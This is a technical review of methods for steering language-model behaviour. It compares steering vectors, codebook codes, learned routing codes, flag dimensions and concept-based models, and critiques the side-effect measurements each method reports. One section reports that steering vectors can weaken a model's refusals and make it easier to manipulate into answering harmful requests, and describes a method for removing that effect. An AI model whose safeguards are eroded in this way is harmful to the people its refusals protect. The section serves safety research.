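Yang and colleagues tested for damage on eleven measures, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. They scaled each loss to the range of its measure and averaged the results. In the same two Gemma models, no method that steers activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more average damage.

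The best recent methods still had much smaller side effects than difference-of-means vectors. This table shows changes on the 0-to-2 scale for the 2B model, with each method at one chosen strength. The last two columns cover the same kinds of request in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Fluency lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, other languages |
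|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

A-PSR learns a direction at every layer and a gate that sets the steering strength based on the current activation. Compared with difference of means, it increased the concept's presence about four times as much and reduced fluency about a quarter as much. Its main drawback was lower relevance, as the text was fluent but answered the request less well.

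With difference of means, the concept gain was about the same in the other languages, at 0.31, but both losses more than doubled. A vector tested only in English could therefore look much safer than it would be in a model used in many languages.

### Knowledge and safety can come apart

Recent evaluations often find that steering causes little loss of knowledge. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU and on a test of factual recall typically changed by less than 5 percent, but the steered models became easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests. A broad loss of ability can't explain the weaker safeguards, because accuracy changed so little.

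*MetaSteer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a learned steering method. Knowledge and truthfulness changed little overall, but steering weakened refusals in some contexts. A stable MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that a steered model is safe to use.

Steering can also lower a model's scores on tests of knowledge. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. The method corrects activations that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text. In this model, activations for neutral text also fell on that side, so the method kept correcting answers that had nothing wrong with them. Limiting steering in this way protects a model's abilities only if ordinary text doesn't trigger the correction. Using the same method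 to steer the same model towards compassion left its abilities largely intact.

### Training vectors to do less damage

Yang and colleagues found that vectors learned by training usually have a better balance of effect and damage than vectors computed from averages or taken from an SAE. This makes sense, because a vector trained on example replies gets a high loss if it ruins the reply. An average describes how two sets of activations differ, but calculating it doesn't involve testing what happens when the vector is added.

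Bao and colleagues also limit the damage by steering only a few tokens of the prompt. On *AxBench*, their vectors beat ones that act on every token. The vectors also kept a better balance between general ability and resistance to prompts meant to suppress the concept. The effect could fade as the text gets longer, but it held up over about 1,000 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes CAST, a method that learns a correction to an existing steering vector. The correction is meant to remove the part of the vector that weakens safeguards and keep the part that steers. With the corrected vectors, scores for knowledge, mathematics and instruction following were mostly within a few percentage points of those with the original vectors, some higher and some lower. If the separation also works for other side effects,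 some of the damage a vector does comes from how it was made and is avoidable.

### What is known about forced codes

No comparable measurements exist for codes. Tamkin and colleagues printed sample texts and wrote that the model introduces the topic "in a largely natural way", but they did not score fluency, knowledge or off-target changes. They measured the accuracy of codebook models without steering them, so their figures show how adding codebooks affects accuracy, but not how forcing a code does.

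A judge would probably score the sample war article that turns into one about a video game high for the concept, reasonably well for fluency, and low for relevance to its opening. The codes therefore seem to share at least one side effect with A-PSR, whose text also stayed fluent but became less relevant. A few printed samples can't show how often this happens.

### Are codes safer because the model knows them?

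Forcing a code plausibly does less harm than adding a steering vector. During finetuning, the later layers of a codebook model learn to use sums of codes, and a forced code is one of the vectors in those sums, at its usual length. A steering vector can move an activation somewhere it never went during training, and Anthropic's team suspected that adding features produces states that are "ungrammatical" for the model.

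The finite state machine experiment supports this argument. Swapping state-plus-digit codes made the model predict almost exactly as it normally does in the target state. If the swap had disrupted the later layers, the predictions would probably have matched neither state. So forcing familiar codes can leave the rest of the computation working normally, at least for one token in a very small model with k = 1.

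With k = 8, steering may produce a combination of codes that never occurred in training, even if each code did. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible sets of eight codes, and finetuning on Wikipedia used only about half a billion tokens, so each head encountered a tiny fraction of them. Ordinary text must also produce new sets, which the model handles, but those codes are likely to fit together because all eight resemble the same activation. Steering inserts a code regardless of whether it fits with the others. Replacing all eight codes with copies of one takes the network even further from its training, because that never happens in normal use.

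Steering can also leave different heads carrying information about different subjects. To steer toward football, the operator changes codes in eight heads, but the other 376 can still respond to a text about a war. Later layers then receive information about both subjects. Adding a vector to the residual stream has the same problem, since the original subject remains there too.

The later layers' familiarity with a code also depends on how often it was active in training. A code that is active once in a million tokens would have appeared only about 500 times during the Wikipedia model's finetuning, so the later layers would have had little training on it. Topic codes that stay active through whole passages are probably much more common.

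Forcing a code also deletes the information in the code it replaces, which may include a character's name or the fact that a quotation is still open. Even if later layers handle the new code perfectly, they can't use the deleted information unless another part of the network also holds it. Adding a steering vector leaves the rest of the activation in place, and at moderate strengths later layers can still use it.

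Finally, the argument applies only to broken text, and many side effects don't break the text. Suppose most of the football articles in the training data are about men. Forcing a football code could then make the model write "he" more often in every steered text, because the later layers learned what usually accompanies that code. The sentences would still be fluent, and a keyword count for football would score them as successes without detecting the change in pronouns.

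## Can discrete choice and continuous vectors be combined?

Steering involves deciding which change to make and how large to make it. With a codebook, the first decision is a choice from a numbered list, and a steering strength α keeps the second continuous. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 combine discrete choices with continuous values. Like the original codebook model, they all require training the language model itself, so none can steer an existing model without training it.

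### A code that selects a vector

The closest combination is Dynamic Latent Routing (DLR), in which a discrete code selects a continuous vector. Yu and colleagues divide a text into chunks of four tokens. At the first token of each chunk, a small linear layer called the router reads the activation at one layer and scores 32 codes. Each code a has its own learned vector eₐ, and the model adds the chosen code's vector to the activations of all four tokens at that layer:

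h ← h + αeₐ

This is ordinary vector steering, except that the vector can change every four tokens. Suppose α = 1, e₁ = (0, 1) and e₂ = (2, 0). An activation of (3, 1) becomes (3, 2) if the router picks code 1 for that chunk, or (5, 1) if it picks code 2. α stays fixed, but training can make some vectors longer than others, so the codes can differ in strength.

DLR adds the chosen vector to the activation, rather than replacing the activation as a forced code does. A choice among 32 codes carries 5 bits, but this doesn't create a bottleneck because the original activation also passes through. A log of the codes therefore records exactly what DLR added, but not the other information the network passed on. DLR also takes much less compute than a large codebook, because its router scores 32 options once per chunk instead of comparing each activation with 10,000 codes.

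### Search, selection and update

Nobody tells the model what the codes should mean. For each training text, DLR goes through three steps:

1. Search: sample several sequences of codes from the router.
2. Select: run the model with each sequence and keep the one that gives the text the highest probability.
3. Update: adjust the model, the vectors and the router together.

A text of 200 tokens has 50 chunks and about 10⁷⁵ possible code sequences. DLR samples eight of them in the main experiments, though an appendix gives the default as four and reports no gain from doubling it. Suppose one sampled sequence gives the text a log-probability of −6.0 and another gives it −5.2. DLR keeps the second, makes the text still more likely with those codes, and trains the router to choose them next time. At test time there is no known text for comparing sequences, so the router must already have learned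 to choose good codes.

The training loss for a text x and its selected codes a is

L = −log p(x) − log [p(x | a) / stop-gradient(p(x))] − w₁ log p(a | x) + w₂ KL

The first term trains the model to predict the text without codes, and the second trains it to predict the text with them. The third trains the router. The last is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that pushes the use of codes towards a fixed pattern, with a few common codes, many rarer ones and no immediate repeats. Without this term, almost every chunk got the same code.

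The second term has the same gradient as −log p(x | a) alone, because the stop-gradient makes p(x) a constant. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe this term as rewarding codes that improve on the unsteered model. When they replaced the first two terms with −log p(x | a), accuracy fell by about 2 to 5 points on average, depending on the dataset. They attribute the drop partly to the missing comparison with the unsteered model, but the replacement changed the gradient only by removing the first term.

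The search seems to help, though by less than the reported averages. Sampling one sequence instead of several lowered accuracy by 5 points on average. For Qwen3-0.6B, the reported drop on science questions is 7.7 points, from 55.3 to 47.6 percent. However, the full method scored 55.3 at layer 1, while the run that scored 47.6 is labelled as using layer 14. The full method scored only 49.2 at layer 14, so the drop at that layer would be 1.6 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, both runs are labelled with the same layer, and removing the search lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

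The method is inspired by a theorem about decision problems in which rewards change over time. In these problems, a search can build the best plan by joining shorter ones. The theorem doesn't apply to DLR, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because the reward depends on the model being trained.

### Thirty-two codes against one

Yu and colleagues finetuned six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. To see whether several codes help, they also trained a version with only one, which adds the same learned vector to every chunk. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

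| Method | ScienceQA | GSM8K | StrategyQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 61.8 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 85.6 |
| One learned vector | 66.4 | 78.9 | 70.3 | 83.8 |
| DLR with 32 codes | 80.6 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 87.2 |

ScienceQA contains school questions on science and other subjects, and GSM8K contains mathematical word problems. StrategyQA and CSQA test multi-step reasoning and common sense.

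Across the six models and four datasets, 32 codes beat one vector by an average of 4.2 points, and one vector beat ordinary finetuning by an average of 2.4. The largest gain was 14 points over one vector, on ScienceQA. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of codes increased from 1 to 4, 8 and 32, but did not rise further at 64.

The smaller gains are uncertain. Yu and colleagues report two different scores for a single vector on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, 63.5 and 60.0 percent. This 3.5-point difference is about as large as the average gain from 32 codes on that dataset. They also report DLR at the best layer for each model, which favours DLR if the single vector's layer was not chosen the same way. Layer choice can't explain the ScienceQA result on Qwen3-8B, where even the worst layer tested with 32 codes scored 71.5 percent, compared with 66.4 for the single vector. On the two smallest Qwen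 models, however, the worst layers scored slightly below the single vector.

A single vector is also a poor proxy for steering. Adding the same vector to every token acts much like adding a bias term, which ordinary finetuning could largely imitate by changing the weights. In steering, an operator normally adds a vector to a frozen model to cause a particular change, and can adjust or remove it for each request.

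DLR also beat two methods that insert tokens into the text instead of adding vectors. With one of them, TokenAssorted, which inserts discrete codes, Qwen3-0.6B scored 15.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 46.0 percent with ordinary finetuning. Yu and colleagues suggest that inserted tokens disrupt the text and need more training than one pass through a small dataset. However, with Qwen3-8B, TokenAssorted reached 69.7 percent on ScienceQA, better than both ordinary finetuning and one learned vector. So inserting discrete codes as tokens can also work, at least in the larger models.

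### Removing and randomizing the codes

Setting α to zero in a trained model, which removes every code's vector, lowered accuracy on ScienceQA by 3.4 to 17.4 points, depending on the model. Replacing the chosen codes with random ones lowered it by 2.6 to 11.7 points.

For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 80.6 percent with the chosen codes, 68.9 percent with random codes and 63.2 percent with none, so part of the benefit did not depend on choosing the codes well. A shared direction is unlikely to explain this part, because the vectors in this model are almost perpendicular to one another. Most of the benefit did depend on the choice, since in all six models the drop in accuracy from using random codes was 66 to 89 percent of the drop from removing the codes.

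Removing one code at a time had smaller effects. Yu and colleagues tested four codes in each of the four Qwen models and found average losses of 0.7 to 2.7 points, but accuracy rose in some subjects and fell in others. Without code 0, Qwen3-0.6B scored 3.6 points higher on biology and 4.0 points lower on physics. Removing Qwen3-4B's own code 0 raised its accuracy on chemistry by 9.8 points.

The sample answers suggest that removing code 0 corrected the model's mistakes in some of these cases. When asked for an animal's genotype in a biology question, the model answered "short fur", which is a visible trait. With code 0 removed, it gave the correct symbol, FF. In a chemistry question, it called a can of soda fizzing over a chemical change, then correctly called it a physical change once the code was removed.

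Yu and colleagues chose these examples from the subjects where removing a code helped, so they may overstate how much a code controls the way the model answers. With many subjects and several codes, some large changes in both directions would occur by chance. The effect of removing a code could also depend on which codes replace it in the chunks where it would have been active.

### Arithmetic with one code per digit

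Six-digit arithmetic is easier to study because the steps of the calculation are known. Yu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional activations to add and subtract. The model uses one of 30 codes for each digit of the answer.

Carrying is the hard part of addition. In 959,271 + 040,756 = 1,000,027, the tens column produces a carry. The next four columns each add up to 9, so the carry passes through all of them. To write the first digit of the answer, the model has to account for the carry produced five columns to the right. The code t21 appeared in such chains of nines 93 percent of the time.

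The model used 23 of its 30 codes. For most of them, one type of step made up at least 70 percent of their uses, but a few codes were much less specialized. The most common, t1, appeared at five answer positions, and no type of step made up more than 24 percent of its uses. The profiles call for some caution, because the paper gives two conflicting ones for code t20. In a heat map it is 84 percent specialized in passing on a borrow, but in a table its most common step is only 24 percent of its uses.

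Accuracy was 95.5 percent with the chosen codes. It fell to 26.6 percent when the codes were shuffled among the positions of a problem, to 12.3 percent with random codes, and to 0.1 percent when a fixed placeholder replaced every code. The placeholder might disrupt the network just because it is unfamiliar. Shuffling is better evidence because it keeps the same codes and changes only their positions.

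Yu and colleagues then tried to correct wrong answers by swapping one code. At the three answer positions where carrying matters most, some replacement code corrected 27 to 31 percent of wrong answers. At the other two positions tested, the rates were 8 and 2 percent.

These rates count an answer as fixed if any of the 29 other codes fixes it, so luck could explain much of the success. If each swap had an independent 1.1 to 1.3 percent chance of fixing the answer, at least one of the 29 would succeed 27 to 31 percent of the time. An operator would also have to know the right answer to pick the successful swap. The best single rule, replacing t16 with t25 at one position, fixed 10 wrong answers and broke 5 right ones.

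A separate test, which transplants codes between operations, does have a random baseline. Transplanting the right codes succeeded 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for random codes, so the right codes added only 18 percentage points. This baseline doesn't apply to the 27 to 31 percent figures, which come from a different procedure.

The state-swap experiment with the original codebook model is stronger evidence that a code can have a particular meaning, because the operator knew in advance which code to insert and what the model should predict afterwards.

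### Does the gain come from discreteness?

Besides being discrete, DLR with 32 codes can add different vectors for different inputs, such as one for a question about genes and another for a question about grammar, whereas the single-vector version always adds the same one. The ability to vary the vector could account for all of the 14-point gain on ScienceQA.

A fairer control would keep the router and all 32 vectors but mix them continuously, using the router's probabilities as weights:

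h ← h + α(p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₃₂e₃₂)

With the two vectors from the earlier example and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the model would add the mixture (0.8, 0.6), whereas DLR would choose the likelier code and add (0, 1). If the mixture did as well as DLR, choice based on the input would explain the gain. If it did worse with the same amount of training, discreteness would explain part of the gain. Yu and colleagues varied the number of codes, the chunk length and the search, but these experiments don't separate the two explanations.

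Choosing a new code more often doesn't always improve results. With a new code at every token, Qwen3-0.6B scored 42.3 percent on ScienceQA, worse than with one constant vector. Four tokens per code worked best overall, perhaps because longer chunks make the codes easier to learn.

DLR chooses codes that help the model answer correctly, and the experiments did not test whether forcing a code could make it write about a topic such as football or in a more cheerful style. The codes do track school subjects to some extent, but many features that detect a concept are poor at producing it.

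### On-off flags in fixed places

If training put each concept in a known place, with known values for on and off, an operator wouldn't have to search for a direction or a strength. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, trained the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini this way. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of its residual stream as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each concept has one to four neighbouring dimensions, which should hold a fixed positive value when the concept is needed and zero otherwise.

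Training has two stages. In the first, Ye and Cui write the correct values into the flags at every layer, so the model can learn to use them before it has to produce them. In the second, they stop writing the values and penalize the model for getting them wrong:

L = L_LM + λ · L_position

L_position is the mean squared difference between the flags' actual and correct values. λ grows during training, which gradually puts more weight on getting the flags right.

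The training data are about 50,000 synthetic texts labelled for the five concepts. Each label records whether the text requires knowledge of a concept, not whether it mentions the word. For example, a prompt about the world's most popular pet counts as involving dogs even if the word never appears. After training, the flags were reliable from about the fifth layer on.

To steer, the operator overwrites a flag at every layer. If the on value is 5, this adds 5 to a flag at 0 and nothing to a flag already at 5. The intervention therefore works like clamping a feature, except that training has already set the direction and normal strength. The operator does not overwrite the other 3,056 dimensions, which remain continuous.

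Ye and Cui show the effect on the prompt "Tell me a funny story". Without forcing, the model writes about an inventor who builds a device to translate the language of birds. When the flags for animals and dogs are on, the story is about a dog called Rover. If the programming flag is also on, the story is about a dog that learns to code. When the animals flag is on and the dogs flag is off, the characters are an owl and a squirrel.

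The last story is weak evidence that the off setting works, because the unforced opening has no dog either. A prompt that asks for a dog is a better test, and Ye and Cui report more dramatic effects when they suppress something the prompt requests. But the steering evidence is a set of examples with no success rate or fluency score, so it can't show how often forcing a flag fails.

Their other experiment tests whether the model still stores the concepts elsewhere. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect each concept from the activations at layer 10. The probes could use all 3,072 dimensions in the original model, but only the 3,056 outside the flags in the trained model.

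| Concept | Original model (%) | Trained model, without flags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Cats | 77.8 | 59.7 |
| Animals | 82.0 | 72.2 |
| Food | 84.0 | 74.6 |
| Programming | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0 | 85.4 |

Probe accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points for concepts with flags, but by only 1.6 for finance. According to Ye and Cui, once the flags reliably supply a concept, a second copy wastes space that the model can use for something else. General damage from finetuning is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have lowered accuracy for finance by a similar amount. But much information remains outside the flags, especially about programming, which the probes still detected 93 percent of the time. When a flag contradicts this information, the information may have no effect, or it may sometimes override the flag and make steering fail. Steering success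 rates for each concept would help show which happens.

General ability declined only slightly. Perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) rose from 11.04 to 11.16, a loss increase of about 0.011. Adding codebooks to the WikiText model raised its loss by 0.33, though the models and training data are too different for an exact comparison.

Reserving more dimensions for flags raised perplexity, from 12.04 with 64 dimensions to 12.22 with 128. At about three dimensions per concept, 128 dimensions would hold around 40 concepts, far fewer than a codebook or a sparse autoencoder offers. The designer also has to choose and label those concepts before training, so the method suits a short list of properties that an operator expects to control often.

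### Named concepts with adjustable weights

Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, has a much longer built-in list. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in several masked tokens at a time instead of always writing the next one. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company used automatic labelling to assemble more than 33,000 concepts and mark where they occur in over a trillion tokens of training text.

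Just before the final scoring step, the model splits its activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for concepts the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. A sigmoid function gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1. If two concept vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2) and their weights are 0.9 and 0.25, then k is (1.8, 0.5). A codebook would either include each vector at full length or leave it out.

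Unlike a codebook, this method also keeps everything the concepts miss, in ε, so the three parts always add up to the original activation. Training sometimes removes part of ε, which discourages the model from relying on it. As in Ye and Cui's first stage, training begins by supplying the correct concepts and later relies more on the model's own predictions.

Guide Labs estimates that the concept module adds a small overhead that does not grow with the amount of training. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This suggests that a model of useful size can have built-in concepts, which the codebook experiments did not establish. But a model with continuous weights and a full remainder avoids the tight bottleneck that put codebook models at a disadvantage.

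The operator steers by choosing a concept from the list and adding its direction, scaled to length 1, at every masked position and at several layers. The strength is

γ = τ / (largest effect of the direction on any token's score)

If the target τ is 10, a direction whose largest effect is 0.5 gets a strength of 20, and one whose largest effect is 2 gets a strength of 5. The same τ can therefore work for all concepts. However, the calculation covers only a direction's immediate effect on the output. The model also adds the vector at earlier layers, and later layers can transform it before it reaches the output.

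Guide Labs also found that subtracting a concept can make unrelated words more likely. Removing the direction for publishing made words such as "Publisher" less likely, but it made words such as "problem" more likely because the concept had contributed negatively to their scores. If a concept contributes 3 to one word's score and −2 to another's, subtracting it lowers the first score by 3 and raises the second by 2. Guide Labs' correction applies the subtraction only to words with a positive contribution, so the second score stays the same.

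*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored each text for quality and for how well it expressed the concept. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the average quality score by 16 percent, from 1.633 to 1.371.

The reported overall score, 0.997, is the harmonic mean of these two averages. *AxBench* instead averages the scores of individual replies, which can give a much lower result. The 0.997 therefore doesn't show that Steerling steers better than the methods in *AxBench*.

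Nguyen argues that steering works because the model uses these concept directions in its own predictions, whereas other methods have to estimate a direction afterwards. This is a plausible advantage, but the test doesn't include a comparison with steering vectors added to an ordinary model. It also doesn't test discreteness, because although the operator picks a concept from a discrete list, the concept's weight in the model and the steering strength are both continuous.

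### Discrete actions that earn rewards

A discrete choice can also guide generation without an operator. *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CoLA, which gives a language model a small set of learned actions. Reinforcement learning can then use rewards to train the model to choose among those actions instead of among all the tokens in the vocabulary.

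*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) applies a later version of this design to models that process images as well as text. It uses a codebook of 128 actions and three networks built on the same base model. During training, the first network infers from the next token an action that would help predict it. The second produces that token from the text so far and the action's vector. The third learns to choose the action without access to the next token. Reinforcement learning then changes only the third network, so the second, which generates the text, stays fixed.

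At each step, training explores 128 options instead of about 152,000 tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests of role-play and personalized conversation, this did about 4 percent better on average than reinforcement learning on tokens. Jia and colleagues report better results on agent tasks, with no loss of the original model's abilities.

An operator could presumably force an action, but someone would first have to work out what it does. The actions come from looking one token ahead, so they may describe the next word more than a lasting topic. If the 128 actions divided the vocabulary evenly, each could narrow it to about 1,200 tokens. Forcing one of these actions at every step might restrict the kind of word the model writes without keeping it on a topic such as football. As in DLR, the experiments measure how well the model does a task when a learned policy makes the choices.

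### Binary features on a frozen model

Binary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could test discrete steering without retraining the language model. Steering experiments with SAEs normally set a feature to a continuous value, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. If the feature's weight f could only be 0 or 1, forcing it on would change the activation by

h ← h + (1 − f)d

where d is the feature's direction at its learned length. Tokens where the feature is already active would stay the same, and all others would receive d. The operator would have no α to choose.

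Quirke and colleagues' binary features were often readable, but that doesn't show how well they would steer. The fixed length may well be too short to steer well, because Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features well beyond their normal range. Scaling d up to strengthen the effect would bring back a continuous strength.

The experiment would still be useful because it could compare binary features, continuous features and ordinary steering vectors on the same frozen model. Finetuning could not then explain differences between the methods, as it might with a codebook model. But a frozen model has not learned to work with binary features, so a poor result would not rule out discrete steering in a model that has.
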